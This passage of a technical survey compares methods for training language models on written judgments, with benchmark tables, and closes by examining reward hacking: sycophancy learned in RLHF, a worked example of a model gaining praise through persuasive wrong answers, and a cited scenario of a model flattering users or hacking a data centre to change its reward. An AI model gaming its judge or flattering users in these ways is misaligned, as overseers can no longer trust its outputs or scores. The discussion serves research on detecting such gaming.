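| Method | AlpacaEval, cold | AlpacaEval, warm | TruthfulQA, cold | TruthfulQA, warm | Summaries, cold | Summaries, warm |
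|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.87 | 81.09 | 36.28 | 45.44 | 10.87 | 23.44 |
| Forward prediction | 7.11 | 33.21 | 34.28 | 37.69 | 38.51 | 38.46 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 10.22 | 36.67 | 35.61 | 39.01 | 35.29 | 37.46 |
| ILF | 4.01 | 79.31 | 37.03 | 45.65 | 25.44 | 34.66 |
| ILF with DPO | 3.11 | 83.22 | 41.84 | 51.51 | 10.77 | 28.18 |
| CUT | 61.06 | 90.73 | 49.33 | 52.58 | 39.89 | 40.12 |

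CUT scores highest in every column, and its lead on AlpacaEval from a cold start is more than 50 points. But Shepherd contains no satisfactory answers, which puts any method that imitates the answers in the data at a disadvantage. The forward-prediction baseline uses the two-term loss, so it trains the model to write 1,317 flawed answers. Hindsight relabelling trains on the same answers with complaints in the prompt, and since the data contains no praise, the model can't learn what kind of answer should follow praise. Both methods lower the chat model's AlpacaEval score by more than 40 points.

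On the summary data, which does include good answers, forward prediction is the best baseline, scoring 1.4 points below CUT from a cold start and 1.7 below from a warm start. Much of CUT's advantage on general instructions therefore seems to come from handling data that consists entirely of bad answers. This is useful, since people comment most on failures, but it is a narrower advantage than making better use of judgments in general.

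ILF depends on how well the model can rewrite. The base model barely follows instructions, so its refinements make poor training data. The chat model rewrites well enough for ILF with DPO to improve on it. The result nearly ties with CUT on the average of four benchmarks that include TruthfulQA (61.34 against 61.47). Most of CUT's remaining lead is on AlpacaEval. The form of ILF that Xu and colleagues describe is also weak, because it uses one refinement per answer and no selector. The selector accounted for about a quarter of the improvement in Scheurer and colleagues' summaries.

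Researchers' tests of their own methods call for caution for other reasons too. Xu and colleagues chose CUT's three settings from 24 possible combinations and report no similar search for the baselines. Their results also appear to contain a copying error. On three of the benchmarks, ILF has exactly the same scores from a cold start as from a warm one, which is unlikely with two different starting models. The table above does not include those scores.

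### A critique or a correction

Zeng and colleagues use a form of forward prediction that avoids both problems that hurt it in that comparison, because it trains only on the judgment and its data includes plenty of good behaviour. They had agents attempt customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop (τ²-Bench) and purchases in a simulated online store (WebShop). An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then marked each wrong step, wrote a critique of it and supplied a corrected step. Every version of the training also imitated the correct steps at a low weight, so the versions differ only in how they treat the mistakes.

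The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed. "Correction only" removes the mistake from the context and trains on the corrected step, much like pseudo-improvement. "Critique only" leaves the mistake in the context and trains on the explanation.

| Task and model | Before | Correction only | Critique only | Critique, then correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
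| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

Critiques alone beat corrections alone in all eight rows, by an average of 6.3 points, or 3.8 without the last row. When the researchers left the mistake in view for the corrections, critiques still led in every row, by 5.0 points on average. Some individual gaps are too small to trust, since τ²-Bench had 60 test tasks and WebShop 100, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any one row.

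This is the best evidence that forward prediction can beat pseudo-improvement on equal terms, but the expert had seen the reference actions, and a good critique often implies the right step. For example, "you cancelled the order before the customer confirmed" contains most of the correction. "Critique only" training therefore leaves out the corrected action but can still include information about it.

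Zeng and colleagues also trained the three smaller models to imitate full demonstrations by the expert. On τ²-Bench, this worked slightly better than critiques with corrections for two models and worse for the third. Mixing the two kinds of data improved the first two further. On WebShop, imitation lowered the models' success rates to between 15% and 19%, because they kept searching for products until they ran out of turns. They had apparently learned how the expert explores but not when it stops. A demonstration may contain more information than a judgment, but it leaves out the situations that a weaker model gets into.

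### Feedback from conversations

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), an earlier experiment by a different group, found that training on corrections worked better than training on written comments. Paid crowdworkers talked to chatbots that each had about 3 billion weights, and most of the chatbots could search the internet. The workers rated each reply as satisfactory or not. If a reply was unsatisfactory, they wrote what was wrong with it and then supplied a correction, which could be a better search query, the relevant search result or a better reply. To learn from the written comments, the researchers used forward prediction on the comment alone.

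| Training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 (%) | Good replies, SeeKeR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Written comments | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Corrected replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Corrected queries, search results and replies | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Good/bad labels, best method | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Labels and all corrections | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Workers' comments on faulty replies helped, but less than corrected replies did. They also helped slightly less than good/bad labels used with the best method, which steers the model away from bad words as it writes. The amount of data doesn't explain why corrected replies helped more. The first round of training data had about 18,700 faulty replies for workers to comment on, and only 6,601 of them came with a corrected reply.

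The conflict with Zeng and colleagues is most likely due to the quality of the comments. Crowdworkers in the middle of a chat write what comes to mind, while Gemma 4 31B was given the reference actions and told to explain each fault. The 2022 chatbots were also much weaker models and may have been less able to work out from a comment what they should have written. The corrections, however, came from people who knew what reply they wanted.

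Xu, Ung and colleagues warn that ordinary users may behave differently from paid workers, and that asking for detailed comments could drive them away. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) instead treats the user's next message as the feedback and applies self-distillation, with that message in the self-teacher's prompt. Many such messages have nothing to do with the previous answer, as when someone who has just asked for an email to a teammate then asks for 27 × 4. In these cases the training signal was close to zero, because the new message barely changed what the self-teacher would have written. Forward prediction, by contrast, would train the model to produce "What is 27*4?" as a comment on the email.

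### Two methods on top of reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues compare self-distillation by rewriting with feedback modelling, their version of forward prediction. Both methods supplement reinforcement learning with GRPO on two-attempt conversations, so the experiment tests what they add to training on a score, not whether they can replace it. The table reports results for first answers, as the fraction correct for puzzles and maths and as a score from 1 to 10 for writing. DAPO and DeepMath are two sets of training problems.

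| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH-500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
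| MATH-500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The most informative baseline is GRPO with two attempts, because that model also receives the judgments during training. On Knights and Knaves, its first answers were correct 35% of the time, compared with 80% for self-distillation and 88% for feedback modelling. All three methods used the same judge, so the difference must come from how each method uses the judgments. Binary Matrix is the exception, because GRPO with two attempts already solves nearly all of it.

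Feedback modelling leads on MATH-500 and all three puzzles, though only narrowly on Binary Matrix. Self-distillation leads on both writing tests. The AIME results are too close to show which method is better, as the test has only 30 problems. Song and colleagues suggest that self-distillation does well on writing because the model writes similar text with or without the judgment. They also suggest that judgments are easier to predict in maths and puzzles because the feedback there is "more subjective", probably a slip for "less subjective". Feedback modelling may also do better on puzzles because the judgments contain reasoning steps that the model can reuse, whereas predicting that a reader will find an ending abrupt doesn't supply a better ending.

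The gains are much larger on puzzles than on maths. The puzzle tests use new examples of the same kinds of puzzle the model practised, while the maths tests use problems from collections that were not used in training.

Song and colleagues also report results for second attempts, which the model made after reading a judgment of its first. Before training, the model solved 58.3% of MATH-500 on the second attempt. After feedback modelling, it solved 56.7% or 63.6% on the first attempt, depending on the training problems, so it did about as well alone as the original model did with the judge's help. When the trained model also read a judgment, it reached 77.1% or 79.3% on the second attempt, so it still benefited substantially from the judge.

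Part of that help came from the judge's own ability, since some of its judgments state the correct answer. In one problem about a sum of cubes, the learner used the right method but made an addition error, and the judge gave the correct total, 56,841.

Another baseline, Feedback Descent, uses judgments to improve the prompt without changing the model's weights. It scored 8.25 on LitBench, well above both versions of GRPO, but made almost no difference on the puzzles and lowered the WritingBench score to 5.30. Apparently, a model can learn what kind of story readers like from a better prompt, but not how to solve logic puzzles.

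### Judgments against scores

Song and colleagues compared full judgments with a single sentence telling the model whether its previous answer was correct. They tested both kinds of feedback on Knights and Knaves and MATH-500, with self-distillation and with two-attempt GRPO. Full judgments gave better results in nearly every case. The exception was first answers on Knights and Knaves with GRPO, where the two worked about equally well. Without a loss that trains the first answer on what the judgment contributed, the extra detail had little effect on those answers.

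This comparison is a good test of whether a detailed judgment is more useful than a verdict. It doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the words and how much from the judge's knowledge, because the bare sentence removes both. Using a judge no better than the learner would show more clearly what the words add.

Xu and colleagues compared CUT with DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection in which GPT-4 scored and commented on four answers to each instruction. DPO used every pair of answers with different scores, and CUT used the comments. CUT did badly at first because the comments mostly praised the answers. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to judge the same answers again and identify the specific mistakes in each. Using the new judgments for 1,000 instructions, CUT beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 37.5 points with one starting model and 23.0 with another. DPO was slightly ahead on two multiple-choice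 benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison is hard, and this one favours CUT in at least two ways. CUT got a second round of judgments written to suit it, while DPO kept the original scores. CUT also fine-tunes directly on satisfactory answers, which greatly helps a model that can't yet follow instructions, whereas DPO learns only from comparisons between answers. Training a model only to imitate the answers GPT-4 called perfect would have shown how much the judgments added.

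Answer length may also explain some of the gap, because GPT-4 judges the answers in AlpacaEval and language models often give longer answers higher ratings. When asked how US states got their names, the DPO model wrote a short paragraph, while the CUT model wrote a numbered list of all 50. The longer answer wrongly traced "Wyoming" to a Dakota word, but the name comes from the Delaware language.

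For self-distillation, the usual comparison is between SDPO and GRPO on LiveCodeBench. Hübotter and colleagues reported that SDPO led by 7.6 points, 48.8% to 41.2%. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* repeats the experiment with the same model and a similar set-up. SDPO scored about the same, 47.3%, but GRPO scored 45.6%, which cut the lead to 1.7 points, or about two of the 131 problems. In Agrawal and colleagues' runs, SDPO led by 6.2 points. The apparent benefit of the judgments therefore depends a good deal on how well the researchers tuned the method that doesn't use them.

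The same paper reports two settings in which GRPO clearly outperformed SDPO. In the first, SDPO started from a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and performance soon collapsed to almost nothing. Training the self-teacher to use feedback delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The paper's explanation is that the base model can't interpret the feedback in its prompt, which corrupts the target for the student. ILF probably failed from a cold start for a similar reason. The second setting was competition maths, where SDPO also collapsed, while GRPO brought Qwen3-8B to 83.8% on MATH-500.

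### Combining the methods

Because the methods use a judgment at different points in training, more than one method can use the same judgment. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) add the loss for forward prediction to the loss for self-distillation by rescoring. After each action, the agent learns to predict the environment's response, and the self-teacher reads that response and rescores the action. Training uses no task rewards.

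With Qwen3-8B, the combination beat SDPO by 6.4 points on τ-bench, a customer-service test, and by 10.7 points on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps. It also beat GRPO by 4.1 and 3.6 points respectively, even though GRPO had rewards to train on. Guo and colleagues find that learning to predict feedback makes the self-teacher better at using it, and that self-distillation improves the predictions.

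The feedback consisted of tool outputs and error messages, not written assessments. A model that learns to predict a database's replies learns how the database works, which helps with almost any later action. Learning to predict a critic's opinion may help less, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive for combinations that use judgments.

### The trade-offs

The table splits self-distillation into rewriting and rescoring because they take different amounts of computation. "Extra text" means text the model must generate beyond the answers, excluding the judge's work.

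| Method | Use of the judgment | Fate of a bad answer | Extra text | Ability the model needs | Tolerance of vague judgments | Needs a score? | Prompt at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction (judgment only) | Text to write | Stays in the context | None | Little | Poor | No | Question |
| Hindsight relabelling | Condition on the answer | Model imitates it under the complaint | None | Must sometimes answer well | Fair | Not in the loss | Question and praise |
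| Pseudo-improvement | Instructions for a rewrite | Dropped, or the rejected half of a DPO pair | One or more rewrites | Must follow the judgment | Fair with a good selector | Usually, to select | Question |
| Unlikelihood training (CUT) | Evidence about faulty words | Marked words become less likely, others more | None | Must connect complaint and words | Probably poor | Only good or bad | Question |
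| Self-distillation, rewriting | Instructions for a rewrite | Its score helps set the baseline | One rewrite per answer | Must follow the judgment | Fair | Yes | Question |
| Self-distillation, rescoring | Context for the self-teacher | Self-teacher rescores every token | None | Must already follow instructions | Safe, but learns little | Not in the loss | Question |

The entries on ability have the strongest evidence. ILF and SDPO both failed from a cold start, while Critique Fine-Tuning improved three base models. Forward prediction requires less ability because the model trains on text that somebody else has already written. The entry for hindsight relabelling follows from its formula, which can only reweight answers the model already gives. CUT should need a model that understands complaints, yet it produced its largest gain from a cold start. Perhaps a base model can connect a complaint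 with the words it describes before it can follow an instruction, or perhaps the gain came more from the style of the answers.

Evidence on vague judgments is less complete. In the clearest contrast, forward prediction collapsed with Luo and colleagues' vague judgments, while hindsight relabelling matched GRPO with judgments in the same style. The tests with unrelated user messages showed that rescoring is safe when the feedback is irrelevant, but a vague judgment could still do damage if it shifts the self-teacher's style. The CUT experiments cover only praise, which worked badly. They don't test vague criticism, but CUT would probably have little basis for choosing which words to mark, because a judgment such as "incorrect and poorly reasoned" doesn't favour one word of the answer over another.

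Pseudo-improvement can work even when the judgment is vague, because asking for another attempt often helps by itself, as it did with the Reddit summaries. But if the judgment doesn't guide the rewrite, the result depends on the selector. By analogy, the same should apply to rewriting in self-distillation, where the reward replaces the selector. Song and colleagues' test with bare verdicts supports this only in part, since it shows that detail helps but not how well the method works with a long, vague comment.

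A method that keeps scores out of the loss can still depend on them elsewhere. Luo and colleagues used known solutions and scores to prepare their data, and SDPO worked best when the self-teacher was shown successful attempts, which first had to be identified. Critique Fine-Tuning comes closest to using no scores at all, but its judge still ended each judgment with a verdict of right or wrong.

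## How good the judgments must be

All of these methods need written judgments, which can come from paid annotators, ordinary users, stronger models, the model itself, or tools such as compilers. These sources detect different things, and their prices vary enormously.

### Sources and prices

Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on data collection and human evaluation for their work on summaries, or about $6 for each of the 6,398 Reddit posts in their data. That also covered a comparison of two summaries, an ideal summary and the later evaluations, so a judgment alone cost less. On a selected sample of the comparisons, two annotators agreed about which summary was better only 70% of the time, so they sometimes saw different faults or weighed them differently.

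Scheurer and colleagues' own judgments may have been more useful than those of paid annotators. In their 2022 study, 100 of their own judgments were enough for ILF to beat FeedME, while 100 from paid annotators were not. They suspect the difference lies partly in how the judgments were written.

Language models write judgments for far less money than people do. Ding's pipeline for assessing and relabelling failed agent runs cost about a seventh of a cent per training example. Xu and colleagues describe human judgments as very expensive and used GPT-4 for their online rounds. But a model judge makes mistakes, as GPT-4o did in Critique Fine-Tuning, and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a judge.

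Compilers and test suites take almost no compute to run and seldom report an error that isn't there. But they only report symptoms. If the error message says that line 73 divided by zero, the model still has to work out why the divisor was zero. Compilers and test suites also can't detect that a story ends abruptly.

### Replies from real users

Users comment on answers for free in ordinary conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* tested whether a model can learn from such comments through self-distillation, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used two training sets of 14,000 conversations each. One came from a filtered version of WildChat, which keeps the roughly 3% of conversations with signs of feedback, such as complaints or requests for a revision. The other was picked at random. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B.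 IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, and Arena-Hard contains difficult user requests.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and code | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 |
| Filtered conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 |

The filtered replies helped a little on every test, and the random ones helped even less. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on maths and code. Imitating the logged answers can't explain its gain, because ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut the model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

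One difficulty is that many replies express a personal preference. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted critical feedback from real conversations and used a model to classify whether each piece should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Only 47.9% was classified that way. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. This is good feedback, but a shared model that learned from it would start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

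A developer whose model serves one person wants such replies. In another experiment in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Qwen3-8B played a user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 replies from this simulated user, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 replies, the model soon adapted. Real users are less consistent, and they may not comment at all.

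Users also see only one answer at a time. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) applies forward prediction to an assistant that writes a draft, predicts the user's reply and revises the draft before showing it. The training target for the draft shown is the user's actual reply. The discarded drafts have no replies, so the method uses a simulated user to generate a reply to each one. A company with only logs of real conversations would first have to build such a simulator, and the assistant would learn any mistakes the simulator made.

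### How much a judgment has to say

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran a controlled test of how much a comment's detail helps. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard requests and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them. For example, it removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Gemini also wrote three comments on each error, one explaining how to fix it, one pointing out the problem, and one stating only that something was wrong. Two models then revised the answers. The table shows the percentage of planted errors they fixed.

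| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Gemini could fix most of the errors without any comment. For Qwen, nearly half of the total benefit came from adding how to fix the error to a comment that already identified it. Pseudo-improvement and the rewriting form of self-distillation both depend on such revision, so they need judgments that the rewriting model can act on. A strong model might need only "the weight is missing" to reach $110, while a weak one might need "multiply by 4 pounds per pack".

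With comments from real conversations, the share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors because the automatic check for whether a revision addressed the comment agreed only weakly with human annotators. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model that has read a comment is also bound to address it more often than one that hasn't.

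The most worrying result for pseudo-improvement is that a strong model, used as the selector, often failed to pick the correct revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted error only when it had the comment. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the revisions made with and without the comment, which it did not see. It preferred the correct one just 54.6% of the time, and 34% of the time in the real conversations. A selector like this would often discard the refinements in which the judgment had made a difference.

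The same experiment shows why a model is a poor judge of its own work. Its judgments are less reliable on errors it needs help to fix. When Gemini 3 Flash compared Qwen's revisions, it chose the correct one in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error unaided, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed the comment to fix the error.

Hindsight relabelling needs less detail. Luo and colleagues trained one model on judgments written like a professional reviewer's ("Correct and clear; succinct and logically sound") and another on judgments written like an ordinary user's ("That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow"). Average accuracy in mathematics was 35.3% with the reviewer-style judgments and 32.8% with the user-style ones, which was still 5.8 points above the base model. This difference probably understates the gap between real users and reviewers, because GPT-5-nano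 wrote both kinds of judgment and was given the correct final answer, so it could easily tell whether an answer was right even when writing as an ordinary user.

Luo and colleagues argue that their method needs only judgments that aren't deceptive. A polite judge who praises almost everything is still less useful than a blunt one who writes "wrong" or "right". The judgments also have to vary, because otherwise the model can ignore them.

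CUT needs judgments that identify the error, which is why it did well on UltraFeedback only after GPT-4 had judged the answers again. Even accurate praise for a clear explanation doesn't help CUT identify faulty words.

Critique Fine-Tuning's collapse on vague comments suggests that forward prediction needs better judgments than the other methods do. Even a detailed judgment can do harm if it is wrong.

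### One wrong judgment, method by method

Suppose the judge of the answer about James's beef writes, "The method is right, but 5 × 5.50 is $25.50." This judgment approves the method, which is the real mistake, and "corrects" the multiplication, which is the only sound step.

Forward prediction would train the model to write both false claims. No later step checks them, and predicting them does not train the model to recognize that the price is per pound.

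In pseudo-improvement, the rewritten answer would probably be "5 × 5.50 = $25.50". A selector that scores rewrites on whether they incorporate the feedback would rate it highly, and the model would learn an answer with two mistakes instead of one. With DPO, it would also learn to prefer $25.50 to $27.50. A selector with access to the correct answer would reject the rewrite.

Hindsight relabelling would do less damage here, because the model would learn to write "$27.50" when the prompt contains this odd remark, which users are unlikely to include. False praise, such as calling the answer "correct and clear", would be much worse, because training would make "$27.50" more likely when the prompt contains the same words that are used at test time.

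CUT might not penalise anything. It marks words that are more probable given the complaint than given praise, but this complaint makes a wrong product more probable, and 27.50 is the right one. If it marked nothing, CUT would treat the whole answer as acceptable and fine-tune the model on it. If it did mark "27.50", it would penalise the one correct calculation. In both cases, the price "5.50" would go unpenalised and become more probable.

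In self-distillation by rescoring, the student moves from "27.50" towards "25.50" if the self-teacher gives the judgment more weight than its own arithmetic. Otherwise, the student learns very little. In both cases the student still prices each pack, and the judge's approval may slightly reinforce that decision. When the self-teacher rewrites the answer instead, the new answer receives no reward, so the student doesn't learn to imitate it.

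Only methods that check the rewritten answer against a known solution work reliably with this judge. But these checks are mainly available for tasks where a scalar reward is also easy to get.

### Teaching a model to judge

A developer who can't afford a good judge for every answer can buy a few thousand judgments and train a cheaper judge to imitate them. Xu and colleagues found that a judge trained on 3,000 examples barely improved the model it was judging, while one trained on 5,000 raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 4.17 points. The first round with GPT-4 as the judge had added 8.7 points to the chat version of Llama 2.

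When Xu and colleagues then added harder examples to the judge's training data, the judge began to write judgments that called an answer of 100 incorrect and gave 100 as the correction. It had apparently learned to phrase a correction without learning to check the answer. Any model that learns to judge by imitation runs this risk, because it can predict most of the words in a judgment from the usual phrasing.

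An alternative is to reward the judge for the effect of its judgments. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* does this with a method called RCO. As described earlier, a judgment's usefulness U is the share of comparisons in which refinements based on it beat the original answer. The critic, as the paper calls the judge in training, writes four judgments of each answer, and training minimises the average of

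½ [log (p_new(j | x, y) / p_old(j | x, y)) − (U(j) / β − log Z)]²

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the judgment before and after training, β controls how far the critic may move, and Z is the average of exp(U / β) over the four judgments. Suppose that their scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and that β is 0.5. The loss is then zero when the first judgment has become 1.75 times as probable as before and the last 0.43 times as probable.

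This takes a lot of computation. With five refinements per judgment, compared in both orders, a model with 72 billion weights must make 40 comparisons per answer, or 320,000 for the 8,000 answers in the training set. Cutting this to four comparisons per answer made the results only slightly worse.

The next table shows how accurately a group of Llama models answered maths questions before and after revision. The first two rows had no critic, and the others used Llama 3 8B as the critic. GSM8K is a collection of school problems like the one about beef.

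| Revision | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 42.1 |
| Without a critique | 22.9 | 54.4 |
| Untrained critic | 25.4 | 58.1 |
| Critic trained to write critiques that a model prefers | 21.9 | 60.8 |
| Critic trained with RCO | 32.3 | 71.0 |

A critique can read well without helping a model revise. On MATH, models did slightly better when they revised without any critique than when they used one from a critic trained on preferred critiques. Human evaluators found that this critic's analysis was often thorough but its suggestions were vague. They preferred RCO's critiques by only 38.0% to 29.5%, but preferred the refinements based on them by 47.5% to 27.0%.

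RCO relies on a model to compare the refinements, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that such a model may overlook real corrections and favour changes of style. The gains in maths accuracy show that RCO's critics learned to do more than prompt changes of style. The choice of comparison model also mattered surprisingly little. Results were about as good when the critic compared the refinements itself as when stronger models did.

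Where a program can check the final answer, the reward can come from that check instead. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics for a model that answers, reads the critique and answers again. They first rewarded the critic whenever the second answer was right. This critic was too cautious and mostly encouraged the model to keep its first answer. They then gave a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right one. The resulting critic was too aggressive and led the model to change many right answers to wrong ones.

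A simple calculation can account for both failures. Assume that an objection fixes a wrong answer as often as it spoils a right one. Under the first reward, objecting scores higher on average than approving only if the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. The model got 66% of the GSM8K problems right, so a critic that can't tell good answers from bad ones does best to approve them all. Under the second reward, objecting scores higher once the chance of a mistake exceeds one in six. Since 34% of the answers were wrong, the same critic does best to object every time.

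Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. In the first, it gets a reward for correctly stating whether the answer is right. In the second, it gets a reward when the revised answer is right, plus 0.2 for a correct verdict. A KL penalty in the second stage keeps the critic close to its first-stage version.

With Qwen2.5-3B in both roles, accuracy on MATH rose from 36.9% without a critic to 44.2% with a critic fine-tuned on examples and 48.6% with Critique-RL. The fine-tuned critic's verdicts were correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for Critique-RL. Removing Critique-RL's first stage lowered MATH accuracy only to 47.6%. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the fine-tuned critic lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%, while Critique-RL raised it to 56.7%.

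Every critic did better when a checker with the known solutions identified the wrong answers and the critic only had to explain the mistakes. A tool that gives reliable verdicts and a model that explains them may therefore judge better together than either would alone.

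## Whether verbal judgments can be gamed as scores can

A judge's random errors mostly add noise to training, but training can push the model to exploit systematic ones, such as a preference for confident prose. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation. The model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stalls or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives sycophancy as a major example. Models become more inclined to agree with users during RLHF because the reward model gives higher scores to signs of agreement. Some researchers hope that written judgments will be harder to exploit.

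### The safety case from 2023

Scheurer, Chen and their co-authors argued for the safety of language feedback when they introduced ILF in 2023. Their first argument is that scores can be ambiguous. Suppose an agent runs to the right, reaches its goal and gets a good score. The score doesn't show whether the overseer liked the agent reaching the goal or running to the right, so the agent may run the wrong way when the goal moves. A comment that it should always run to the goal removes the ambiguity.

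The second argument is that an overseer can comment on the process as well as the result. A model trained only on results can get a high reward by any means, such as flattering the user or, in their most extreme example, hacking a data centre to change the reward. An overseer who comments as the model writes, runs and rewrites a program can object to a bad method before it produces a good-looking result.

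Written judgments also let people steer a model without writing demonstrations. Someone who couldn't write a working program may still be able to explain what is wrong with one, and can spend their time where the model needs the most help.

The argument about ambiguity is the most convincing of the three. The ILF experiments provide little evidence on the second argument, because the annotators judged finished summaries and programs. The selector in ILF for summaries can favour a change that only appears to incorporate the judgment. Choosing among five refinements exploits this weakness only slightly, but many rounds could exploit it much more.

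Scheurer, Chen and their co-authors acknowledge that ILF doesn't solve scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that people can't properly assess. A judge who doesn't notice that the beef answer omits the weight can't mention the omission in written feedback or lower the score for it.

### Equal accuracy at a lower score

Luo and colleagues claim that their feedback-conditional policy avoids the reward hacking often seen with scores. Their evidence is the comparison with a model trained by GRPO on the 0-to-10 scores that GPT-5-nano gave alongside its judgments.

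Both methods reached peak accuracy within 30 online steps and ended with almost the same accuracy in mathematics. Later in training, however, GPT-5-nano scored the feedback-conditional policy's answers lower than GRPO's. GRPO's higher scores therefore brought no extra accuracy, as one would expect if it had trained its model to game the judge.

GRPO's score may instead reflect clearer or more complete answers, which the benchmarks wouldn't show. The judge scored overall quality after assessing each answer's rigour, completeness and clarity as well as its correctness. If GRPO did game the judge, it lost little or no accuracy by doing so.

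GPT-5-nano could also compare each answer with the right one, so a model could bluff about the rigour of its reasoning but would struggle to get a wrong answer accepted. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about judges that can't check the answer, where gaming is most worrying. A better test would hide the right answer from the judge, train a model with each method until the judge's approval stopped rising, and then count the wrong answers among those it approved.

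### Praise is a reward too

Luo and colleagues' own derivation gives a reason to doubt their claim. As the section on hindsight relabelling explained, conditioning on praise j⁺ produces the policy that maximises

E[log p(j⁺ | x, y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term, the reward, is high for any answer that the judge is likely to praise, whether the answer is good or merely looks good. Luo and colleagues also work out a special case in which the judge praises every right answer and no wrong ones, so there is nothing to exploit and the policy gives only right answers. With any less reliable judge, an answer that fools the judge gains probability just as a good one does.

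To use invented numbers, suppose a model's answers are initially 10% right, 89% obviously wrong and 1% wrong with very persuasive working. The judge praises these 90%, 10% and 99% of the time, respectively. The table shows what happens if each round conditions perfectly on praise.

| Rounds | Right answers (%) | Persuasive wrong answers (%) | Answers praised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
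| 1 | 48 | 5 | 53 |
| 3 | 87 | 12 | 90 |
| 10 | 79 | 21 | 92 |
| 25 | 48 | 52 | 95 |

For three rounds, the model improves because most praised answers are right. By then, the obviously wrong answers have almost disappeared, and the model can earn more praise mainly by being more persuasive. Praise keeps rising while accuracy falls, so the model is reward hacking even though it received no scores.

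Stopping early limits how far a trick can spread. An answer can receive praise at most 100% of the time, so one round can multiply its probability by at most 1 / p(j⁺ | x), where p(j⁺ | x) is the overall rate of praise. In the example this limit is 1 / 0.19 ≈ 5.3, so a trick that starts at 1% can't exceed about 5.3% after one round. A trick that the reference model never uses can't spread at all.

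The reward also has an upper limit, because the logarithm of a probability can't exceed zero. A trained reward model may have no such limit, so one bizarre answer could get an enormous score. The limit is an advantage over such reward models, but not over GPT-5-nano's scores, which stop at 10.

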